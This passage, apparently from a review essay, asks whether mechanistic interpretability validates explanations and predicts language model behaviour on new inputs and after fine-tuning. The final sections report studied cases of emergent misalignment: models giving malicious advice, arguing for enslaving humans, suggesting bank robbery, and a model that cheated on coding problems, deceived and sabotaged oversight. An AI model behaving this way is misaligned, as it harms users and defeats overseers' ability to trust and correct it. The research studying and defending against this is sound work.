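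*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) planted hidden routes in four language models. The routes were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, and the researchers could switch them off to see which interventions depended on them. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase like "The king from Paris said that". Among the interventions that produced the intended answer, those that used a planted route tended to produce activations closer to normal ones than the others did, so distance from the nearest normal activation identified them worse than chance (AUC-ROC 0.21 to 0.46).

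Looking at later layers worked better. Liu and Chen restricted each later neuron to its range in normal runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the intervention's effect disappeared. The method identified the wrong-route successes well (AUC-ROC 0.82 to 1.00) when the planted route pushed individual neurons out of their normal range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was abnormal, the AUC-ROC for the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70.

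DAS readily used the planted routes. When Liu and Chen trained it on the pronoun task in models where such a route drove neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of its successful interventions depended mainly on the route. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range neurons. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on one grammar task, but only when the researchers prevented DAS from using the direction that normally carries the answer. The problem may therefore be rare in ordinary work, though this check would miss routes that keep every neuron within its normal range.

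### Finding a fact and editing it

Even if patching shows where a model stores a fact, that location is a poor guide to where editing the weights will change the fact. One common editing method adds a small correction to a single table of weights so that, for example, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". According to Makelov and colleagues, Hase and colleagues (2023) found that such edits can work even where the model does not appear to store the fact. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the fact was stored.

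Dormant routes may explain this. Makelov and colleagues show that swapping the activation along one direction in an MLP is roughly equivalent to this kind of edit. The edit can create a new route to "Rome" without changing the mechanism that produced "Paris". They also cite evidence that editing one fact often fails to change others that follow from it. For example, an edited model might say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome but still give directions to it from the Louvre.

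### How many explanations fit?

Even if an explanation passes every test and none of these problems applies, other explanations might pass the same tests. Méloux and colleagues check this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough for them to list the possibilities. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1. XOR can be built from simpler operations in several ways, including "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a".

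They first looked for circuits by deleting every possible combination of neurons and connections and running what was left as its own network. They found 85 circuits that made no errors. They then tried to assign a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", to each neuron so that the operations matched the neuron's activations. The circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in all, an average of about 536 each.

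Méloux and colleagues started from procedures for computing XOR and searched for them in the network. They tested only two procedures but found 159 ways of matching them to the neurons with a perfect IIA. Both procedures had perfect matches, so IIA could not determine which one the network followed.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so it gives researchers few chances to rule out interpretations, and a language task would give them many more. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, so size alone does not remove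 the problem.

An alignment map is a function that translates a network's activations into a procedure's variables. DAS normally uses a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction permits far more complicated maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a more extreme result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*: if any reversible map is allowed, then under fairly mild assumptions any network that performs a task matches any procedure for that task.

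The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that some activation at each layer can produce each possible output. A map can then act as a lookup table. In the adding example, it could identify a, b and c from the activation, calculate a + b itself, and choose a replacement activation that makes the network print 12. It could do this even if the network never calculated a + b.

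Sutter, Minder and colleagues produced such maps in practice by training flexible ones on Pythia language models with random weights, using the task of choosing between two names. IIA reached 100% even though these models could not do the task. When the maps were restricted to rotations, IIA came close to 100% only for a fully trained model, and during training it roughly followed the model's ability to do the task.

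Circuits can also vary with the inputs researchers use to find them. Bayat Makou and colleagues had five Pythia models copy sequences of tokens, so that after "A B C D … A B C" the right answer was D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the models' training data, and automatically extracted 75 circuits. The circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common tokens and contained different connections. These differences could easily be mistaken for evidence that the models use different mechanisms for rare and common tokens.

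Further tests suggested that different circuits can share a mechanism. Connections found with one group of tokens also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most of the groups kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches with the same group of tokens also gave different circuits, so part of the variety among circuits comes from the search. Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers that used two different rules, and their tests detected the difference, so the method can find separate mechanisms when they exist. Counting circuits can therefore overstate the number of mechanisms. This finding helps less with the XOR network, where the rival explanations included different procedures.

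They also found that a common way of scoring circuits overstates their accuracy. If a circuit includes one connection out of a component, some evaluations keep all of that component's outgoing connections. This raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the connections the search had selected.

### Ways to narrow the choice

One reply to the lookup-table result is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives a reason to do so. If a simple formula can extract a piece of information, later parts of the network can probably read it too. The article also notes that no pretrained large language model was then known to store a causal variable in a form that such formulas could not read, although some small networks do. Sutter, Minder and colleagues are less confident, because other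 studies suggest that some concepts are stored in more complicated ways. Allowing only simple maps would miss those concepts.

Simple maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female but connects to nothing. A map could link this neuron to the direction that controls whether a verb is singular or plural. Swapping "man" for "woman" would then change "is" to "are", as if the model used gender to choose the verb. They trained such a map on Pythia-1B, without adding a neuron, and it produced the same misleading effect. The map was only slightly more flexible than a rotation, and they prove that rotations can fail in the same way under stricter conditions.

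A more plausible example comes from Llama-3.1-8B, which adds two-digit numbers with about 99% accuracy. The hypothesis was that the model stores whether to carry a 1, as the carrying machine does. If so, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 = 91 with the "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer to 81. A search using rotations did not find such a variable, but a search using the slightly more flexible map did, and swapping the variable's value changed the answers as predicted.

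But when Sutter, Yao and colleagues deleted the two dimensions that the map used, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The same kind of map could use the carry signal to shift the answer by amounts other than 10, which a real carry would not do. The carry signal was present in the model, but the map had connected it to a separate direction that changes the answer. Another part of the model might have compensated for the deletion, but these results are good evidence that the model was not using the carry signal to add.

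Another reply is to demand predictions about new cases. The flexible maps that scored 100% on randomly weighted models failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, which suggests that the maps had memorised names. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that claims about a network's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They describe a neuron that makes a translation model choose the Spanish masculine "el" for "the doctor". If every doctor in the data is a man, the neuron might respond to doctors or to men, and only the first would show that the model infers gender from a profession. Researchers could find out which by testing sentences about female doctors and male teachers, but not by intervening on the neuron in the original sentences, however precisely they did so.

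Shared benchmarks let researchers compare methods on the same models and tasks. MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller and colleagues, 2025), covers both finding circuits and locating variables. On most of its tasks for locating variables, methods score higher the more often their interventions produce the predicted answer. This shared measure makes it harder for researchers to choose a favourable test after seeing the results, but a method can still score well when its interventions produce the predicted answer through a different mechanism from the one proposed. The doubtful carry variable in Llama came from an MIB task.

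An earlier benchmark, CausalGym, shows the same problem. Tanyel and Ayvaz calculate that DAS typically does two to three times as well as copying the whole activation on CausalGym's main score. CausalGym also reports selectivity, which is based on a control task with arbitrary labels. DAS was typically no more selective than copying the whole activation, except in the two smallest models. Liu and Chen's planted routes are a stricter benchmark because the researchers know which successes are false.

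Some researchers would accept several explanations of the same network. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation, and that physics has more than one formulation of classical mechanics. But those formulations make the same predictions everywhere, whereas two explanations of a network that agree on every tested input might disagree about the next one.

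### What a causal claim licenses

A successful swap supports a claim about control, namely that on inputs like those tested, setting this part of the activation to a certain value changes the output in a certain way. That may be all an engineer needs to steer a model, and the carry variable in Llama meets this standard.

Showing that the network itself uses the pattern takes more evidence. Removing the pattern should damage the behaviour, unless there is evidence that other parts compensate. Swapping the pattern should not have a much larger effect than copying the whole activation, and later layers should stay within their normal activity. For example, swapping Texas features for California ones in Claude 3.5 Haiku is good evidence that the Texas features contribute to the answer "Austin", but it does not show that they are necessary, because the graph also contained a direct route from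 Dallas to Austin.

The strongest claim is that one particular procedure, and no other, explains the behaviour. Outside very small networks, nobody can list every alternative, so researchers can claim only that their explanation does better than the alternatives they tested. For the adding network, they would have to think of b + c as a possibility and then choose a source like (4, 6, 8) to rule it out. Even then, the claim covers only the kinds of input they used, since the network might add larger numbers differently.

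## Does knowing the mechanism help predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs?

Researchers identify a mechanism by studying a network on one set of inputs, and they usually hope to use it to predict the network's behaviour on others. They can't rely on those predictions if the network works differently on the new inputs and nobody can tell.

Two groups have tested this directly. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which of one model's answers to altered questions were correct. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which of two rules each of several hundred small models would follow on a new kind of input. Information from inside the networks helped in both cases, but the groups reach different conclusions about whether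 that information has to be causal.

### Spotting wrong answers

Huang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on five tasks: picking out the name that appears only once in a sentence like the one about Mary and John, checking whether a price lay between two limits, naming a city's country, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and responding as if it did not recognise passages from the Harry Potter books.

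They also made two altered versions of each task, with changes that should not affect how to solve it. For example, they wrote the names in Chinese or added typing errors to the question about prices. They chose changes that made the model less accurate so that they could test whether a method spotted the errors. With Chinese names, accuracy fell from 98% to 83%.

They then compared three kinds of predictor. Each predictor scores every answer, and they judged the scores by AUC-ROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The simplest is confidence, the probability the model gave to the words of its own answer, which counts as behavioural because it uses only the model's output. The second is a probe trained on examples of right and wrong answers. It reads activations from a location chosen without knowing that location's function, such as the last token of the prompt. The third uses causal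 variables. The researchers took a mechanism that earlier work had proposed for the task and used distributed alignment search to find where the model stores the mechanism's intermediate values on familiar inputs.

Their main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether such a value still does its job. In the name task, the value is the position of the unrepeated name, first or second. Suppose the model reads that Li Bai and Du Fu were working at the station and that Du Fu decided to give a book to someone. It answers "Li Bai", the first name. The researchers copy the activations that should hold "first" into a run on a familiar sentence, in which Mary and John are at work and Mary gives something away. The model would normally answer "John", the second name. If the copied activations do hold "first", it should now answer "Mary". The researchers repeat this with k familiar sentences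 and calculate

score = (swaps that give the expected answer) / k.

A low score suggests that the model did not work out the position in its usual way, so its answer about Li Bai is less trustworthy.

Value probing, the other new method, needs less compute. It trains a small classifier on familiar inputs to predict "first" or "second" from the same activations, and uses the classifier's highest probability as the score. If the classifier gives 98% to "first", the model has probably settled on a position. A 52% to 48% split means the activations lie near the boundary between the two, so the answer is more likely to be wrong.

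Counterfactual simulation performed best in eight of the ten altered settings and raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. The table covers six of those eight settings and compares the best version of confidence with the best version of counterfactual simulation in each.

| Change to the task | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe at last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
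| Names in Chinese | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Different currency sign | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| City prompt in Japanese | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Example cities all from one country | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Exam question with a misleading fifth option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter request reworded | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

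Confidence became less useful as the model made more mistakes. In one altered version of the city task, the prompt gave two worked examples from the same country. When both were Vietnamese cities, the model was 89% accurate, and confidence and counterfactual simulation each had an AUC-ROC of about 0.93. When both were cities in Suriname, the model's accuracy fell to 72% and the AUC-ROC for confidence fell to 0.739, while that for counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931.

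Part of the advantage comes from knowing where the causal variable is. In the name, price and city tasks, it was not at the last token of the prompt. Moving the same kind of probe from the last token to the causal variable raised its AUC-ROC in all six altered versions of these tasks, by 0.11 on average. In the exam and Harry Potter tasks, the causal variable was at the last token, and the two probes scored almost the same.

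Knowing the mechanism's location is not enough to predict behaviour reliably, though. Value probing uses the right location, but it scored only 0.611 with Chinese names, which is worse than confidence. Counterfactual simulation's score depends on how the researchers judge the effect of a swap. With the new currency sign, it scored 0.856 when they extracted the model's final yes or no, but 0.624 when they compared the opening tokens of its reply.

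### Where the mechanism is poorly known

The exam questions come from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects from international law to abstract algebra. The questions share only their multiple-choice format, so the proposed mechanism covers how the model selects an option, not how it works out the law or the algebra. On the ordinary questions, confidence did slightly better than counterfactual simulation (0.810 against 0.785). When the researchers added a fifth option reading "The correct answer is A", counterfactual simulation did better, but only by 0.04.

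Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that even partial knowledge of a mechanism can help. However, the stronger results come from tasks where people have little need for the method, because they can catch mistakes without looking inside the model. In the name task, the proposed mechanism is a procedure for finding the right answer, and a short program that picks the name appearing once would catch every mistake. A calculator could do the same for the prices, and a list of cities for the countries. Most exam questions have no such program, and on those the method's advantage is small or absent.

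The study shows that activations a model uses on familiar inputs can predict errors on unfamiliar ones better than other activations can. It also gives researchers another way to choose between explanations. Locations in the model with higher interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that give the predicted answer, generally predicted errors better. This relationship no longer held once the accuracy was close to 1, and some early layers had high accuracy but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes those values correctly whether or not it later makes a mistake.

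### Counting brackets or checking their nesting

Li and colleagues wanted to predict how a model would behave on new inputs before running it on them. They trained 270 small transformers, with one to three layers, to label strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules fit all the training examples. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Under the nesting rule, each closing bracket must also match an earlier opening bracket.

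The two rules differ on the string `())(()`. It has three brackets of each kind, so the counting rule labels it true. The nesting rule keeps a running total, adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing one. Here the total goes 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0. It falls below zero at the third bracket, which has no earlier opening bracket left to match, so the nesting rule labels the string false. Every string in the training data satisfied both rules, as `(())()` does, or neither, as `(((())` does.

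All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but they classified new ones differently. About a quarter accepted every new string, as the counting rule requires, and about a tenth rejected at least 90% of them, which is close to the nesting rule. Another 18 models, all with a single layer, accepted a new string only if it began with an opening bracket. That rule gets only about 75% of familiar strings right, so it cannot explain these models' accuracy on them. The researchers suspect the rule is left over from early in training and the finished models suppress it only on familiar strings. If so, a correct account of how these models handle familiar strings would have led to wrong predictions about new ones.

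Li and colleagues looked for signs of the nesting rule in where each attention head attends at the end of a familiar string. Some heads separate places where the running total is below zero from places where it is not. In `)(()`, such a head would give the first bracket either more attention than all the others or less. They called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both kinds of place.

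Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head went on to reject more than half of the new strings. Only 68% of those that rejected more than half had such a head, so checking for one would have missed the rest. No single-layer model had a hierarchical head or learned the nesting rule.

The researchers also tested their predictions on models they had set aside:

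| Information used | AUC-ROC on new models | AUC-ROC on models with unseen training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the training settings were familiar, details of how a model was built and trained predicted its rule better than measurements of its internals did. For a new combination of depth and weight decay, those details were almost useless, while the internal measurements still had some predictive value. But general statistics, such as how far along the string the attention is centred, predicted slightly better than the hierarchical heads, which reflect the researchers' interpretation, even though these statistics involve no idea about nesting.

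### Helpful signs that hinder the rule

Li and colleagues then tested whether the models needed these attention patterns by making every head spread its attention evenly. After this ablation, the models with heads that attend most to the places where the total is below zero followed the nesting rule less closely, as one would expect if those heads help to apply it.

The ablation had the opposite effect on models with what the researchers call sign-matching heads, making them follow the nesting rule more closely. Such a head attends to the places below zero if the whole string ends below zero, and to the other places if it doesn't. The presence of these heads predicted the nesting rule about as well as the presence of the other kind, even though the heads seem to interfere with the rule.

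This result holds only when heads are classified by their behaviour on the new strings. A quarter of the heads that are sign-matching on familiar strings attend instead to the places below zero on new ones. When the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablation tended to weaken the nesting rule for both kinds. The forecasts used only familiar strings, so the heads they relied on may mostly support the rule.

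In the same experiment, ablating heads lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but often changed accuracy on new strings a great deal. The two effects were only weakly correlated across models (0.24), so in these models ablation on familiar strings revealed little about what the same heads did on new ones. This is a wider concern because most of the causal evidence in mechanistic interpretability comes from interventions on familiar inputs. The paper's suggested explanation is that backup components hide the damage on familiar strings but are less reliable on new ones.

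Li and colleagues repeated the test with 79 six-layer models that turn English statements into questions. The training examples included "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", which becomes "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A model could get this right with a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front or one that moves the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main one gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

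In 59 of the models, at least one head in the first three layers attended strongly to the main auxiliary in familiar sentences. These models were more likely to use the grammatical rule on new sentences, and having such a head predicted use of the rule in held-out models with an AUC-ROC of 0.76. Removing the heads' attention patterns changed the models' behaviour on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average, so the heads had little effect on the behaviour they predicted.

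### Signs and causes

The two studies' findings are compatible because they predict different things. One finds that causal variables predict best, while the other finds good predictors that do not cause the behaviour. Counterfactual simulation judges a single answer by checking whether the model reached it in the usual way, so it needs activations that the model uses to produce the answer. Li and colleagues compare whole models, so a head is a useful predictor if models that have it tend to have learned a certain rule. Their paper compares this with genetics, where researchers have linked red hair to tolerance of painkillers. Hair colour might give a doctor a hint about a patient's dose, even though changing the hair colour would not affect the dose needed.

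The methods can also be used at different times. Counterfactual simulation needs activations from the new input, so it can begin only after the model has answered. It could flag a doubtful answer before a user acts on it, but it cannot predict which kinds of question will cause trouble. Li and colleagues' method does make predictions in advance, but to know that the sign was reliable, the researchers had to train hundreds of similar models and test them on the new inputs. That test cannot be repeated for a leading language model, because nobody has hundreds of comparable copies of one.

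In both experiments, a behavioural tester with the same knowledge would have done better. Someone who knows that the two bracket rules differ on )(() can run a model on a few dozen such strings and see what it does. Information about a model's internals is more valuable when nobody knows which inputs to try, which was not the case in either experiment.

### From a mechanism to a particular failure

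Knowing a mechanism can also help researchers choose which inputs to test. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four language models solve short arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68. They found evidence that the models had neither learned a general procedure, as children do, nor memorised the answers.

Nikankin and colleagues found a circuit in Llama3-8B that accounted for 96% of the model's performance on arithmetic problems it gets right. In the middle and late layers, the circuit needed about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total. Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Suppose a second neuron raises the scores of numbers ending in 8, and a third raises those of numbers between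 140 and 160. No single neuron can do the subtraction, but 158 is the only number whose score all three raise. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", and they could assign 91% of the most important neurons to a recognisable type of rule.

Llama3-8B's reliance on narrow rules is a reason to doubt that good results on small numbers will carry over to large ones. A neuron tuned to answers between 150 and 180 doesn't help with 15,800, whereas a procedure that carries digits works for numbers of any length. The mechanism also suggests that when too few rules apply, the model should tend to give an answer that fits some of them, such as one in the right range with the wrong last digit. But the researchers looked for the circuit only on problems the model answered correctly, using numbers up to 1,000 that it reads as single tokens. It reads longer numbers in pieces and may handle them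 by a different mechanism. Testing it on longer sums is the quickest way to find out, and most testers would do that without knowing the mechanism.

A less obvious failure comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line. Much of the text that models learn from has lines of limited width. To continue it correctly, a model has to track how many characters are in the current line, although it receives tokens and never sees the page. In one example, lines have at most 50 characters and the current one has 42. Adding a space and "tin" would bring it to 46, so the word fits. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line.

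The model represents the number of characters in the current line with features that cover overlapping ranges, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65. Attention heads compare this count with the width of earlier lines to estimate how much room is left, and later parts of the model compare that room with the length of the next word. When the researchers substituted a different count by changing only six dimensions of the activations, the model's line-break prediction changed. Removing those dimensions had a large effect only where the next token should have been a line break.

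Gurnee and colleagues then found character sequences, which they call visual illusions, that take over the attention heads involved in counting and disrupt the model's tracking of position. According to Li and colleagues, Gurnee's team proposed this failure after inspecting the heads' attention patterns. A tester who checked line breaks using ordinary prose of many widths would probably conclude that the model had mastered the task, and would have no reason to insert the disruptive characters. Of the examples here, this comes closest to what people hope mechanistic explanations will do.

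It took a lot of work for a minor failure. The paper says that describing the geometry this way takes researchers a lot of time and is harder for concepts less tidy than a character count. The chosen task was also one that the model does very well, which the paper suggests may be why the mechanism was so clear. Models may be harder to interpret on tasks they do badly, where people most want warnings.

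### Prediction as a standard for explanations

Li and colleagues propose that researchers should judge an interpretation by whether it predicts what a model does with unseen inputs, as well as by how the model responds to interventions. Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against three standards for interpretability, one of which is prediction, and find that none meets all three. They give sparse autoencoders and probes a "maybe" for prediction, and judge that attention patterns meet none of the standards. The bracket experiment is evidence against their judgement of attention patterns, at least for small models.

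The case for this standard is that it's hard to meet by accident. Biderman and colleagues give an example from biology. In 1862 Darwin examined a Madagascan orchid with nectar at the end of a tube nearly 30 centimetres long. He reasoned that something must pollinate it, and predicted a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar. Others found the moth more than four decades later. The visual illusions are a small prediction of the same kind, because researchers used the account of the mechanism to find something they had not yet seen.

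Biderman and colleagues call prediction a necessary but not sufficient sign of understanding, because anyone can fit a curve to past results without knowing what caused them. In the bracket experiment, depth, width and weight decay predicted the rule very well until the training settings changed. A test of an explanation should therefore change the conditions. Even such a test does not separate understanding from measurement, since the general attention statistics kept their predictive power after the change as well as the hierarchical heads did.

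### A fair contest

None of these studies compares a mechanistic explanation with the strongest behavioural predictors available. Huang and colleagues used the model's own confidence as their behavioural baseline, but there are better options. Researchers could ask the model the same question in several ways and count how often its answers agree, or have another model check the answer. They could also train a predictor on the text of the questions, or rate the demands of each question, as Zhou and colleagues did.

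Mechanistic and behavioural methods should be compared using the same amount of compute. Counterfactual simulation runs the model once for every familiar sentence it uses, so with 20 sentences it takes about 20 times as much compute as reading the model's confidence. A behavioural method could use that compute to run the model on 20 rewordings of the question. Both methods should also have the same background knowledge. If the mechanistic method may use a procedure for solving the task, the behavioural method should be able to check answers with it.

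In a test between a mechanistic team and a behavioural team, someone outside both teams should choose the unfamiliar inputs, and both teams should commit to their predictions before seeing the results. A third team should use internal signals without any account of the mechanism. Without this third team, a win for the mechanistic team might show only that white-box access helps.

A competition held this year, the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), meets some of these conditions. Entrants predict whether a model that solves an olympiad mathematics problem will still succeed after the problem is changed in a way that should not matter, or that the model should at least notice. The organisers turn each problem into a template with a short program that calculates the answer, so they can produce as many variants as they need. They might reword the problem,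 rename its variables, add irrelevant information or remove something essential. If the model fails on most of the variants, they label its original success as not robust.

Recent models fail in this way. On one problem, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 100% to 60% when the organisers reworded the question. On another, typing errors cut the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 60% to 30%. These are examples the organisers selected, so they do not show how common such failures are.

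The plan was to use 150 problems for development and 30 private ones for the final test, with at least eight models, giving about 240 test cases. Entrants may use weights, activations, token probabilities or any other statistics about a model's behaviour, so behavioural methods can compete on equal terms. In early trials on one model with eight billion parameters, a probe on the last token of the problem predicted robustness with 58% accuracy, and a classifier using the model's uncertainty as it reasoned reached 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures varied between test rounds by about 8 and 10 percentage points respectively, and neither method used knowledge of the mechanism.

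The website for the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* lists an entry deadline of 25 October 2026 and a workshop on 11 December. No results appear to be public yet. The ranking alone may not show much about whether knowing the mechanism helps prediction, because the competition does not separate behavioural from mechanistic entries, and the winner could combine both approaches. The required technical reports should be more informative, especially if they show how much accuracy an entry loses without its internal measurements.

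## Can looking inside predict what a model will learn from its training?

Developers often adapt a language model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. They choose the examples to teach one thing, but the training can also change how the model responds to unrelated requests. A good account of the network before fine-tuning may not be enough to predict these side effects.

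### Emergent misalignment

In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. They had removed comments and variable names that hinted at the flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, but also gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code and argued for enslaving humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

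Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model in which the effect is weaker. They asked it open-ended questions, and a second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Before fine-tuning, 0.08% of answers were misaligned. The rate rose to 4.0% after training on insecure code and 1.3% after training on secure code. Training on subtly harmful advice raised it much more, to 19.8% for medical advice, 25.3% for legal advice and 26.3% for security advice. After training on good advice on the same three subjects, the rate was 0.3% or less.

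Training data can cause emergent misalignment without looking harmful. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, produced it by training models on answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Betley and colleagues found less of it when the users in the training data asked for insecure code for educational purposes, so the effect of the same code depends partly on why the user wants it. Researchers learned both results by training models and reading their answers.

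### Persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) then looked for an explanation inside the model. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and again the models became broadly misaligned. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare activations on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning. They then steered GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most, adding the feature's direction to the model's activations. They kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.

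The strongest of these features responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others respond to sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

The proposed explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. A malicious or sarcastic character would give bad advice about cars, so strengthening that character makes the model more likely to produce the wrong car advice it is being trained on. The same character would give bad advice on other subjects too. For example, one model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

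Wang and colleagues also found signs that the feature could give early warning of misalignment. They varied the share of bad examples in a training set of 6,000. The misalignment test first detected a problem when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature was already substantially more active when 5% of the examples were bad and the test score was still 0%. The feature also became more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. That model scored 0% on the main test, but it was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight in other tests.

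This is some of the best evidence that internals can reveal a change before behaviour does. But the behavioural test had only 44 prompts, and a broader one might also have caught the change at 5%. The signal at 5% may be an early warning or a false alarm, since a developer who stopped there would have a model that seemed to behave well. Researchers also found the feature, like the measures used to track grokking, by comparing models whose outcomes they already knew. When Wang and colleagues ranked features by their activations on the training data, without the misalignment prompts, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were among the top 100, but someone would still have had to recognise which of those 100 mattered.

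Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested the account on four open models. They picked out features whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment, and about one in five caused misalignment when used for steering. Features picked at random from those that had risen most during fine-tuning almost never did. How much a feature rose did not correlate with its effect on behaviour, so a large rise is not by itself evidence that the feature causes misalignment.

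The researchers then tried to use the features to choose data that would make a model misaligned. For each of 23 features, they searched a million web documents for the 1,000 that activated it most and fine-tuned a model on them. The feature became more active in 21 cases. But training on question-and-answer pairs made from the documents for three of the features did not produce coherent misalignment. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time.

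After training on new pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote on the same themes, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% after training on pairs based on random documents. The features therefore helped Vetter and colleagues find relevant content, but they did not reveal that the model-written text would cause misalignment when the human-written text did not. A rise in one of these features is not enough to predict misalignment.

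### Persona vectors and concept ablation

A persona vector is a direction in activation space that stands for a character trait. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, find one without a sparse autoencoder. They ask a model the same N questions under instructions to be evil and under instructions to be helpful, then subtract the average activations:

e = (1/N) Σ h₊(q_i) − (1/N) Σ h₋(q_i)

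Here h₊(q_i) is the average activation at one layer while the model answers question q_i under the evil instruction, and h₋(q_i) is the same average under the helpful instruction. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the method needs only a description of the trait as input.

Chen and colleagues use these vectors to screen training data by comparing the training answers with the answers the model would otherwise have given. If the training answers lie further along the evil vector, the data will probably make the model more evil. A developer can make this prediction before training begins. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination both predicted and controlled the shifts that fine-tuning produced. The natural baseline is another model that reads the data and predicts its effect. That model might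 do just as well with harmful medical advice, but it would have less evidence for predicting a fondness for recorder solos.

The vectors can also prevent a shift. In preventive steering, developers add the evil vector to the activations during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. Suppose the training data would move the model 3 units towards evil. If the developers supply those 3 units, changing the weights in that direction would do little to reduce the training error. The finished model should then behave roughly as well as it did before fine-tuning.

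Casademunt and colleagues (2025) take the opposite approach in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. They find directions that represent unwanted concepts and delete them from the activations throughout fine-tuning. For a direction v of length 1, this replaces an activation h with

h − (h · v)v,

which has no component along v. The model then has to learn the task without using the concept. Someone has to decide beforehand which concepts the model should not use, so the method depends on a forecast of what might go wrong. Kaczér and colleagues did not include it when they compared defences against emergent misalignment, which makes it hard to judge against cheaper methods.

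### Changing the instructions or the data

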